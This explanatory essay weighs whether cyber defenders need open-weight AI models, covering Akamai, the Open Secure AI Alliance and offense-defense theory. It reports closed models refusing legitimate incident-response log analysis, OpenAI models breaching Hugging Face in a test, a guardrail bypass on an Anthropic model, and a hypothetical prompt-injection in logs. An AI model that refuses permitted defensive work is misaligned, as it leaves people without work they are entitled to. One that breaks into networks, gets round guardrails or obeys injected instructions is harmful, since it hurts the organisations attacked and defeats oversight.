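# Do Cyber Defenders Need Open AI Models? The Argument of Akamai and the Open Secure AI Alliance

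## Open models, closed models and the Open Secure AI Alliance

The Open Secure AI Alliance is an industry group that develops and shares open technology for protecting software and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software). The chipmaker Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026, and within eight days it had more than 120 members. Its members hold that network defenders need AI models they can run on their own machines. Mani Sundaram heads the security business of Akamai, a company that delivers websites and screens their traffic for attacks. When Akamai joined, he wrote that defenders "cannot wait for third-party closed platforms to give permission to act". Critics answer that a model good enough to help defenders will also help attackers, and that developers cannot take such a model back once they have published it.

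### What "open" means

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that runs them. Training sets the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and customers send text to the developer's service, or a partner's, and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

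"Open source" is a stricter term. In ordinary software it refers to a licence under which anyone may use, inspect, change and pass on the source code. Weights are a poor match for source code, because they are the product of training and reveal little about the data and methods that went into it. In May 2026 the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2026) tried to settle the vocabulary with a non-binding scale of four grades:

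- Weights Available AI: the developer gives away the weights and the code needed to run them, but the licence restricts their use, for instance to non-commercial purposes or to certain countries.
- Open Weights AI: the developer gives away the same things under a true open-source licence.
- Open Source AI: the developer adds the training code and the training data. Where law or technology makes sharing some of the data impossible, a detailed description may stand in for it.
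- Open Source AI with Open Data: the developer publishes all of the training data, without exception.

The Open Source Initiative, which helped draft the scale, noted that the ministers accept fewer reasons for withholding data than its own definition of open-source AI does. The ministers also asked anyone who describes an AI as "open" to state which parts are available. In everyday use, "open-weight" covers both lower grades.

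Sundaram does not keep to these distinctions in his post. He writes that defence "demands open source AI models", but his example is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the defenders turned to what he calls an "open-weight model". That model was GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them. It has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*.

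*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai has not disclosed the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2, so the model belongs in the second grade of the G7 scale, not the third. This hardly matters for Sundaram's central claim, since a defender in the middle of an attack needs to run a model and has no time to retrain one from scratch. It matters more for the claim, common among alliance members, that openness lets a wide community find and repair flaws. Outsiders can test GLM-5.2's behavior and alter the model, but they cannot examine the data it was trained on the way a programmer can examine the source code of Linux.

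### One skill, two uses

Incident response means detecting, analysing and containing an intrusion, and repairing the damage. Much of the work is reading system logs, lists of commands and any programs the intruder left behind to reconstruct what happened and in what order. These records can be large. The one in the Hugging Face case contained more than 17,000 actions, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the post that launched the group.

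Suppose an incident responder finds a short script on a company server that nobody there wrote. Most of it is scrambled, but she decodes it and finds commands that copy a file of passwords, send the copy to an outside address and then delete the script's traces. Now she knows which passwords to change, which address to block and what to search for on the company's other machines. An AI model can decode the script and explain the commands much faster than she can. But the same explanation would help a criminal who found the script and wanted to reuse it, and he could ask for it in the same words, so the request alone gives little evidence of who is asking or why.

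Attack and defence also overlap at higher levels of skill. Both repairing a flaw in a program and writing an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control, require finding the flaw first. Defenders write exploits too, because a working one proves that a flaw is real and needs urgent repair. Sundaram made much the same observation about a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in *Why AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery Strengthens Akamai's Security Mission* (2026), three months before the alliance existed. Sundaram described the model as able to both discover and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic had used it to identify thousands of flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, and Sundaram counted this as a gain for defence.

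Developers therefore find it hard to sort legitimate requests from harmful ones. They build guardrails, which are measures that make a model or its service decline requests judged harmful. Some guardrails are refusals trained into the model. Others sit outside it, such as a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. A false positive occurs when a guardrail blocks a legitimate request, such as the responder's question about the script. A stricter guardrail stops more attackers but also produces more false positives. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face ran into such refusals in July, when commercial closed models declined to analyse its attack logs.

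### What changes on the defender's own machines

A responder who runs an open-weight model on her company's hardware keeps the evidence within the company. This matters because the records of an intrusion tend to contain passwords, internal addresses, customers' details and the attacker's code. To use a closed model, she has to send that material to the developer or its partner, whatever the contract's terms on storage.

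The developer of a closed model also decides which requests its service will answer and can change the rules at any time. When a company runs its own copy of an open-weight model, no outside classifier screens its requests. The downloaded weights keep any tendency to refuse that the developer trained into them, but the company can train it out. Gene Moody, a technology chief at the security firm Action1, made this point as a criticism in Muncaster's *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026). He argued that once a model runs in isolation, its safety controls are one more layer of software, which anyone with enough skill can modify or remove.

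A closed model's developer can suspend an account or retire a model, and an outage can cut off every customer at once. A downloaded copy keeps working for as long as the hardware does, whether a defender or an attacker is running it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees this as a danger. As Axios summarises his argument, increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. The Linux Foundation, which hosts much of the world's shared open-source software, supports the alliance, but its statement *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) concedes that released weights are beyond any single developer's control and that modified versions can be hard to trace.

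Running such a model also takes equipment, and GLM-5.2 is far too large for an office computer. Dell's catalogue lists *GLM-5.2-FP8*, a version that stores the weights more compactly, as compatible with servers that carry Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI300X and MI355X data-centre processors. A company without such servers can rent the model. In June Willison found nine providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, almost all at $1.40 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input. Having nine hosts to choose from makes a customer much less exposed to one company's decision, but the customer must again send its evidence outside the organisation, and each host can set its own rules. Full control in an emergency is therefore available mainly to organisations that arranged the hardware beforehand.

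### The alliance and its absentees

Nvidia announced the alliance six days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion during an internal test. The news site The Stack also connects the launch with the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came close to the best closed models.

On the first day, the Linux Foundation named 37 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Cisco, IBM, Hugging Face and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Akamai was not yet on the list. Sundaram later wrote that it had joined as an "expanded founding member", by which time there were more than 50 members. On 4 August, Nvidia counted more than 120 in *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Nvidia also kept updating the list in its launch post, which had 122 organisations in late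 October, so nearly all of the growth came in the first eight days.

Nvidia led the group for its first five weeks. On 2 September it handed governance to the Linux Foundation, which described itself as a neutral home for the work, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The group's remit covers models, the harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions so that it can act as an agent), and ways to contain an agent that goes wrong. Membership is open to companies, researchers and governments, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*.

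OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the leading developers of closed models, were missing at the launch. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that they were still missing when membership passed 120, and none of them appeared among the 122 partners in late October. Muncaster found their reasons unclear the day after the launch. According to The Stack, Amodei has since explained that he stayed out because he worries that people will turn open-weight models into weapons, and he wants mandatory safety testing for all AI models.

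Two of the three companies have publicly supported open-weight AI. On 24 July, three days before the launch, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a separate letter in favour of it. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend and that Anthropic did not. All three have also worked with Nvidia on security, having helped it to found an earlier body, the Coalition for Secure AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). Meta signed the letter but is not a partner in the alliance, and neither is Z.ai, whose model is the alliance's main example.

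The companies' positions largely match their financial interests. Axios pointed out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold. Akamai also has a stake because it sells computing services for running AI models on open software. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims carefully, but they do not show which side is right.

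The two camps partly agree. Nvidia wrote in its launch post that the world needs both closed and open models, and Amodei objects mainly to highly capable open models. They disagree about whether defenders would benefit more than attackers from being able to run open-weight models without anyone's permission as those models approach the strength of the best closed ones. They also disagree about whether the developers of closed models could meet defenders' needs in another way, for example by loosening the guardrails for security workers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

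## What Sundaram and other members argue

### Sundaram's post

Sundaram's post announcing that Akamai had joined the alliance is undated. Accounts usually place it in August 2026, but a search index stored a copy on 30 July. Sundaram counts more than 50 members, up from 37 at the launch on 27 July, so he must have published the post between the launch and 30 July.

In roughly the first half of the post, Sundaram argues that defenders need open models because, when seconds count, they "cannot wait for third-party closed platforms to give permission to act". He also argues that open source shortens response times and brings more people into security work. In his view, it lets an organisation use AI without giving up control of its most sensitive data, and it puts a worldwide community in charge of the defences instead of a single vendor. His only evidence about AI is the Hugging Face intrusion,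 in which, he writes, closed tools "tripped up the defenders".

The second half is mostly about Akamai's long involvement with open-source software. In 2025, for example, the company agreed to host the systems that distribute the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. These examples all concern source code, not model weights. Sundaram does not discuss the possibility that attackers will use the same open models, or mention that Akamai was itself using one of the most capable closed models.

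Sundaram had written about that in April, when he reported that Akamai was searching its own systems for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. The company had access through Project Glasswing, an Anthropic initiative. *Advancing Collective Defense with Project Glasswing* (Maudsley, 2026) describes the initiative as bringing together owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before models of similar ability spread, and Sundaram wrote that Akamai agreed.

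The two posts are partly compatible, because a company can arrange access to a model weeks before it searches its own code, whereas an intrusion comes without notice. But defenders get a head start only if equally capable open models arrive later. If someone had published the weights of a model as strong as Mythos in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as Akamai. Sundaram's April position is therefore a reason to delay the release of some open models, and he does not return to it in July.

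### The argument in steps

Other members make much the same case, some of them at greater length. Put together, their statements and Sundaram's yield this argument:

1. An intruder can do damage quickly, so a defender who has to wait loses ground.
2. Attackers already have capable AI, and no provider's rules restrain them, so defenders need AI of similar strength.
3. A closed model may refuse legitimate security work, and the defender cannot overrule the refusal in time.
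4. To use a closed model, the defender has to hand evidence of the intrusion to another company.
5. Defenders do better work with AI that they can inspect and adapt.
6. When many defenders depend on a few providers, one provider's failure or decision can disarm them all at once.
7. Open-weight models are good enough for the work, and a defender who runs one in-house avoids these problems.

Therefore, defenders need open-weight models that they can run themselves.

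Any one of the four arguments, about refusals, exposure of data, lack of control over the tool and dependence on a few companies, would give a defender some reason to keep a local model even if the other three were wrong.

### Four grounds for running a model in-house

The complaint about permission goes back to Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. On 20 July, at least a week before Sundaram's post, he said that open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He feared that during an incident closed models would refuse to examine malicious code, and that the provider would flag the defender's account for sending it.

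Sundaram's phrase "permission to act" overstates this a little. No closed model prevented Hugging Face from shutting down a server or cancelling a password. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Anthropic's models refused "a large part" of the log analysis. Such a refusal still delays action, because responders need the analysis to know which passwords to cancel. However, the delay is hours rather than seconds, since Hugging Face estimated in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI had done in hours what usually takes days. A developer could also remove the delay by approving a defender before any incident, so the strength of this argument depends on how well such arrangements work.

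A defender using a closed model has to send it the attack records, even if the model never refuses a request. Hugging Face said a "second benefit" of using GLM-5.2 was that none of this material left its own systems. Trend Micro, which joined the alliance under the name TrendAI, points out that some governments and regulated companies cannot send sensitive data to an outside AI service, and that a local model is the only way for them to keep full control. It sells these customers open models that run in air-gapped installations, which have no connection to outside networks. The developer of a closed model could in principle install it on a customer's premises too, but would then have to trust the customer with the weights.

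The best figures on the freedom to adapt a model come from CrowdStrike (2026). The company took Llama Nemotron Super, an open Nvidia model with 49 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples) to turn analysts' plain-English questions into the query language that CrowdStrike uses to search security records. The adapted model wrote valid queries 96% of the time and beat the closed models that CrowdStrike tried, though the company doesn't name those models or give their scores. This is good evidence that a small specialised model can outperform closed models at a narrow, frequent job, but weak evidence about harder work such as finding an unknown flaw.

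CrowdStrike's other result is that a purpose-built harness reduced false alarms. When its researchers used frontier models (the most capable available) to look for software flaws in a generic setup, nearly 80% of the reports were false alarms. With CrowdStrike's harness and the same class of model, about 20% were. Several members also argue that the system around the model matters. The Linux Foundation writes that groups of smaller models have often outperformed larger ones because of how engineers connected them, and F5 (2026), which sells network security products, warns that AI security "can no longer stop at the model".

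If the harness matters that much, a defender may not need the strongest model, which helps the case for open models. But a good harness also works with a closed model, so the result is a better argument for sharing harnesses than for publishing weights. The result also applies to attackers. In *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (April 2026), Hugging Face attributed the success of Mythos to a whole system of computing power, training data, software and autonomy, and expected others to build comparable systems.

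The fear of a single point of failure has a recent example. According to Forlini, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's guardrails on cyber tasks. A security team that had built its defences on either model would have been exposed to a decision it had no part in. Nobody could have cut off a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 this way. But open models do not remove dependence entirely. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* observes that the most capable open models are Chinese, so defenders who want next year's version rely on a handful of laboratories continuing to publish.

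### The claim that attackers already have capable AI

Some members state this premise more strongly than others. Trend Micro writes that attackers are "already using AI at scale". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a stronger claim in a launch-day post that the AI researcher Ng (2026) shared: "Attackers have frontier AI." The Linux Foundation concludes that defenders need models of "equivalent capability".

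Huang's example, the Hugging Face intrusion, only partly supports his argument. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for the test that led to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The intrusion is strong evidence of what frontier AI can do to a company's network, but it does not show that criminals have equally capable AI with reduced safeguards.

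Where attackers get their AI also matters. If they mostly trick closed services into helping them, or steal access to those services, keeping weights private protects less than it seems to. If they mostly download open-weight models, open releases help attackers as well as defenders. On 16 July, before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face did not know whether it had faced a closed or an open-weight model, and said that no usage policy had bound the attacker in either case. That is enough to explain why its responders felt outmatched, but not to decide whether more releases would help, because attacks with closed models strengthen the case for open releases and attacks with open-weight models weaken it.

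### Are weights like source code?

Much of the members' confidence in openness comes from the history of software. The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that open source earned its place in the economy by being "observable", and that the same principle must now secure AI. Sundaram also draws on this history, using examples from Linux.

With source code, the principle works roughly as follows. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 20-character name but copies in whatever text arrives without checking its length. An attacker can send a longer text that spills into neighbouring memory and changes what the program does. Anyone who reads the source can find the faulty line, see why it is wrong and propose a length check. Once the maintainers accept the fix, everyone who updates is protected from this attack.

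Suppose a security team's AI model overlooks malicious commands whenever the log also contains an instruction to ignore them. Outsiders can discover this by feeding it such logs. But they won't find a faulty line to correct, because the model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers. They can fine-tune it on corrected examples, but then they have to test it again, because the fault may survive in another form and the training may have damaged something else.

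Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, trace the difference to two practices in open-source development. Programmers outside a project can propose a change for its maintainers to merge (a pull request), or they can start a separate version and take it in a new direction (a fork). The three argue that neither practice carries over to a model whose training data is secret. Outsiders cannot predict well enough what a change will do, and they cannot rebuild the model, just as no one can work out a cake's exact recipe by taking it apart. Even with a harmless quirk, such as a model's overuse of the word "delve", they can only guess at the cause.

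They were writing about Meta's Llama models, but the point also applies to GLM-5.2, whose training data is also undisclosed. It applies less to Nvidia's Nemotron models, because Nvidia is contributing their training data and recipes to the alliance as well as their weights. Nobel and colleagues may also underrate how much fine-tuning can achieve. CrowdStrike's query translator does the job CrowdStrike wanted, even though it is not an independent successor to Nemotron.

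They also accept part of the analogy. Anyone can test an open-weight model as hard as they like and publish the results, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may test it and how. Researchers also need a network's weights to study its inner workings. Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says that a broad community can examine how models behave, which is a more modest claim than that it can read them.

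Even in ordinary software, finding a flaw is only part of the work. Trend Micro cites a 2026 survey by the security firm Black Duck in which 98% of commercial codebases contained open-source components and 87% had at least one known open-source vulnerability. Trend Micro uses the figures to show how much there is to defend, but they also show that software can go unrepaired after a flaw in it is publicly known. Red Hat, which sells and supports open-source software, emphasizes getting tested fixes back to the maintainers.

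The analogy fails more seriously when it comes to misuse. Open-source security fixes protect users from flaws in their own software, so users want to install them. But someone who uses a model to break into a network has no reason to install a safer version, and his old copy works as well as before.

The history of open source is a much better guide to the code around a model than to the model itself. In its April post, Hugging Face said that openness helps human oversight through the agent's software, rules and logs, which let a person see what the agent did and why. A programmer can read all of these, and an organisation can have them even if the agent uses a closed model.

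### The members' answer on misuse

Several members discuss the danger that Sundaram leaves out. The open letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and, like the Linux Foundation, notes that developers lose control of a model once they release it. Three days later Nvidia, which had signed the letter, wrote in its launch post that the risks "are not unique to open systems". That is hard to reconcile with the letter, because people can misuse both open and closed models, but only the release of weights is irreversible.

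The members reply that closed models are not safe either. Outsiders can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that nobody outside the company sees. Nvidia adds that keeping weights private does not stop a determined attacker from seeking out powerful AI. The events of June and July support this, since someone got around Fable's guardrails and OpenAI's models broke into another company.

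The reply does not show that the two risks are equal. The administration could halt distribution of Fable 5 when it heard of the weakness, and a developer can tighten its safety classifiers for every customer at once. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Frank Teruel, chief operating officer of the security firm Arkose Labs, said the leading laboratories can screen what people ask of their most dangerous models. He said nobody can do the same for open-weight models that trail them by a few months, least of all for copies that people already have.

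### Three conclusions

Members use the same incident and many of the same sentences to support claims of very different strength. (Some of the sentences are literally the same. The Linux Foundation and Trend Micro both write "Openness alone does not guarantee trust" and follow it with an identical list of safeguards, so their statements should not count as independent testimony.)

The most modest conclusion is Hugging Face's advice of 16 July that defenders should choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before an incident occurs. The company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The advice holds if some available open model can do the job, and if a closed model might refuse at a bad moment or the evidence is too sensitive to send away. It would hold even if most attackers used no AI, and whether or not publishing such models was wise.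 GLM-5.2 is already public, so a hospital that stores a copy gives attackers nothing they did not have. Defenders must still decide whether this preparation is worth the cost of the hardware and staff.

Nvidia concludes in its launch post that defenders need "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". This matches what the members do. CrowdStrike used Mythos Preview and OpenAI's vetted-access programme for security work to find more than 2,400 possible vulnerabilities across 43 products within days. Red Hat takes part in Daybreak, an OpenAI programme for cyber defence. Trend Micro credits closed models such as Claude Opus with pushing the limits of raw capability, and argues that customers should not have to choose between open and closed models.

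The conclusion that defenders need open frontier models is harder to support than Hugging Face's advice, because reading a log takes a competent model, but not necessarily one of the best in the world. The members have to assume that attackers have frontier AI and that defenders using a weaker local model would fall behind. They also have to show that closed developers could not meet this need themselves, for instance by approving incident responders in advance.

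The strongest conclusion is that governments should not restrict frontier open models. The letter's signatories, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation all hold a version of it, and Delangue has argued for it most vividly. In a post described in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, he compared weights to steel and finished applications to cars: "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars." On this view, regulators should check the products in which harm occurs, not the raw material. Stanciuc (2026), in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*, reports that by 23 September he had taken the case for open models in defence to the UN Security Council. His comparison suits a company that sells a hiring tool, because a regulator can inspect the tool and fine the company, but an intruder who downloads the weights and builds his own attack agent will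 not submit it for inspection.

The other members qualify their opposition to restrictions. Nvidia opposes "blanket" restrictions, the letter's signatories oppose "premature" ones, and the Linux Foundation opposes "sweeping" ones. A rule requiring developers to test a model's hacking skills before release might not fit any of these descriptions, so the members' stated position is closer to Amodei's call for mandatory testing than the dispute suggests.

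To oppose all restrictions, the members would need a premise beyond the seven: that defenders gain more than attackers when a frontier model becomes public. Even if defenders badly need a model, releasing it may do more harm than good. A release would add little to attackers' power if they already had equally good AI from other sources, so the argument depends heavily on Huang's claim about attackers. Otherwise, the members rely mainly on open models increasing the number of defenders. Trend Micro says these models turn users into builders and builders into defenders. But attackers can also download and build on them, so the outcome depends on which side uses them better.

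## Theory: when does a tool open to everyone favour defenders?

Security researchers faced a version of this question long before anyone published an AI model. When someone finds a flaw in a popular program, publishing it informs both the people who could repair it and the people who could exploit it. The theories from that debate show which facts would settle whether a frontier model should be open, though they do not settle the question themselves.

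### Secrets that attackers can probe

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor, tried to explain why programmers said there was no security through obscurity while soldiers said that loose lips sink ships. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he answered that the right policy depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers assume that disclosure helps attackers little and defenders a lot. Military planners assume the reverse, and each group can be right about its own field. Some disclosures, such as the release of a capable open-weight model, help both sides a great deal.

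Swire concluded that openness helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when no authority can order them to adopt a defence. Defenders of ordinary company networks are numerous and mostly answer to no common authority. People disagree about whether anyone can reach them without also reaching attackers. Developers of closed models try to do this through verified access, which means loosening guardrails for security workers they have checked.

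The programmers' view depends on how easily attackers can try again. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the theory, Swire (2001) compared a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, and everyone who hears about it walks around the pit. Hackers can probe a firewall thousands of times and tell each other what they learn, so publishing a hidden weakness tells them little that they would not soon find out anyway.

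This reasoning applies only partly to model weights. Someone who sends a closed model thousands of requests may learn how to get past its guardrails, and may even train an imitation on its answers, but doesn't obtain the weights. Weights are still a fragile secret. CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire, points out that cryptographers prefer to keep keys secret rather than methods, because keys are easier to change. A developer whose weights leak cannot change the thief's copy. Keeping weights private therefore gives defenders time, and the theory has to account for what they can do with it.

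In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer, went further than Swire and proved that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose that hiding a program's source code makes every flaw five times harder to find. Attackers then need five times as long to find one. But the program's testers were also only a fifth as effective, so they left more flaws behind, and the two effects cancel. The proof assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that the maker fixes each one immediately. Anderson did not think real systems behaved this way. He wanted to draw attention to whatever gives one side an advantage. Slow repair was one of his main examples, because most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had a patch.

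The tie does not seem to hold in practice. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. This is evidence against the assumption that attackers learn little from publication, although it does not measure how much the software's defences improved.

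Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from the debate over disclosing software flaws. Publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers might well have found it anyway and a patch usually takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Many misuses of AI have no comparable remedy. A model that finds software flaws falls between these cases. Developers can in principle patch each flaw it finds, but it may find hundreds at once, in programs whose owners rarely or never update them.

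Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasons this way, they will all publish, and the prediction will come true. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what decision they want the whole field to make.

### What happens when both sides search harder

An open model that is good at finding flaws raises the search power of attackers and defenders together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out what follows in a simple case. A system contains N flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's is enough to find D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is

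min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10 at random, the defender will on average have found only one of the attacker's 10, leaving the attacker with 9. If each side finds 50, the attacker is left with 25. At 90 each, the attacker is left with 9 again, and at 100 each, with none. Equal improvement therefore helps the attacker at first, when the two sides find mostly different flaws, and helps the defender later, when the defender misses few.

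The same formula shows why it matters whether attackers already have frontier AI, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang says they do. If attackers have a strong private tool and find 50 flaws while defenders find 10, attackers can use 45. An equally strong open model that raises the defenders' count to 50 cuts that number to 25. If instead defenders find 50 with a closed model and attackers find 10, attackers can use only 5. An open release that raises the attackers' count to 50 then increases that number to 25. Everyone has the same tool after the release in both cases, so whether it helps or harms security depends on who lacked the tool before.

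Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated. They add that defenders benefit if automated tools tend to find the same flaws. This supports the alliance's argument, because a defender who runs the same model as attackers can find many of the flaws they will find.

Their other assumptions are more favourable to defenders than reality is. The formula leaves out new flaws, which programmers add with every release. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence wins in the long run only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear. The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which leaves out the work of repairing it.

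Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that the result is of little use to organisations that invest nothing in defence. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Many such businesses have been safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI weakens that protection because each extra attack takes less effort. A small firm that runs ten-year-old software and never uses an open model gains nothing from the model's release, but still faces attackers who use it.

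Even diligent defenders have to adopt AI more slowly than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standard ways to assure the quality of AI tools, which slows adoption by defenders in sectors where a mistake has serious consequences. Attackers can accept a tool that often fails. The report does not settle whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall, and says that this depends partly on choices about access.

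### Repair takes longer than attack

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model centred on repair. Defenders have to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. Attackers have to detect the flaw, write an exploit and use it. They can also wait for the patch and compare the new version of the program with the old one to work out what changed. That comparison used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

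In Landolt and colleagues' model, a laboratory chooses when attackers and defenders each get its new system. If both get it on the same day, both speed up, but defenders still have the longer path. If defenders get it first, they can finish some repairs while attackers are still using the previous generation. Mozilla did something like this when it used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release of the model. Landolt and colleagues find that releasing a model early to defenders works better than publishing it immediately or withholding it from everyone. They took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models, so the result is better evidence that a head start helps than of how much it helps.

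A small calculation with invented numbers shows how such a head start reduces exposure to attack. Suppose that on day one a closed model can find a new class of flaw, and its developer gives it to the makers of important software. They need P months to find and patch the flaws and get the patches installed. An open-weight model matches the closed one L months after day one (the capability lag), and attackers download it. The software is then exposed for P − L months if P is greater than L, and otherwise not at all.

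With P = 6 and L = 4, attackers can use the new tool against unrepaired software for two months. With P = 6 and L = 8, defenders finish the repairs two months before attackers get the tool. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, L is zero and the exposure lasts the full six months.

This looks like a strong case for delay, but only for software whose makers had early access. A company that had to wait for the open model gets it in month L, on the same day as the attackers. It can only then start repairs, so it is exposed for six months whether L is 4 or 8. Delay helps such a company only if someone also widens early access. An alliance member could fairly reply that a closed developer's list of approved defenders will always leave out most of the world's small software teams.

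P also varies widely. A browser that updates itself might need one month and a hospital's equipment twelve. With a lag of four months, the browser is safe and the hospital is exposed for eight. L is the right lag to use only if attackers have no faster route. If a criminal group steals access to the closed model after one month, systems are exposed to that group for P − 1 months.

Finding flaws faster does not shorten P by much if patching is the slow step. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces (2026)* models the attackers going after each flaw as a population that can grow while the flaw stays unpatched, and identifies discovery and patching as separate bottlenecks. A defender who finds flaws twice as fast without changing the repair team mostly ends up with a longer queue of flaws to patch.

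There is some evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers. *Cybersecurity AI (2025)* reports on live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. When the defending agents also had to keep their services running, the difference between successful defence and successful break-ins was not statistically significant. But teams in such contests repair machines they control, so they don't have to wait for many customers to install an update.

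### Marginal risk

The usual method for judging a particular release comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that the danger of an open model should be measured as marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it beyond what they could already do with closed models, web search and older tools. An open model that explains a well-known hacking technique adds almost no marginal risk if a search engine explains it too.

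Their method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies had looked at different parts of the problem, which explained some of the disagreement about open models.

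In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated such searches with an open model, and attackers already had other automated tools. They stated three assumptions behind this judgement: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, defenders would invest in using them, and more capable models would not shift the balance dramatically. Their judgement has held up less well than their method, because models that find and exploit flaws without human help cast serious doubt on the third assumption, and publishing the best weights would make the first false.

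It also covers only one side of the ledger, since Kapoor and colleagues say that it cannot weigh added risk against added benefit. A rough way to do both is:

Net benefit = (defenders otherwise blocked × gain to each) − (attackers otherwise lacking the tool × harm from each)

The figures in this table are invented, and all are per year.

| Situation | Gain to defenders | Harm from attackers | Net benefit |
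|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models block 2,000 defenders, and 100 attackers lack an equal tool | 2,000 × $50,000 = $100m | 100 × $600,000 = $60m | +$40m |
| The same, but closed developers approve half of the defenders in advance | 1,000 × $50,000 = $50m | 100 × $600,000 = $60m | −$10m |
| The same as the second row, but half of the attackers already have an equal tool | 1,000 × $50,000 = $50m | 50 × $600,000 = $30m | +$20m |

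With better access to closed models, releasing the same open model goes from worthwhile to harmful. Changing what attackers already have then makes the release worthwhile again. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be reasoning correctly from different beliefs about these two numbers.

The first number is easy to overstate. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics? (2026)* points out that open weights replace a provider's fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking the results. A defender who cannot pay those costs was blocked by more than a guardrail, so publishing the weights is not enough to help him.

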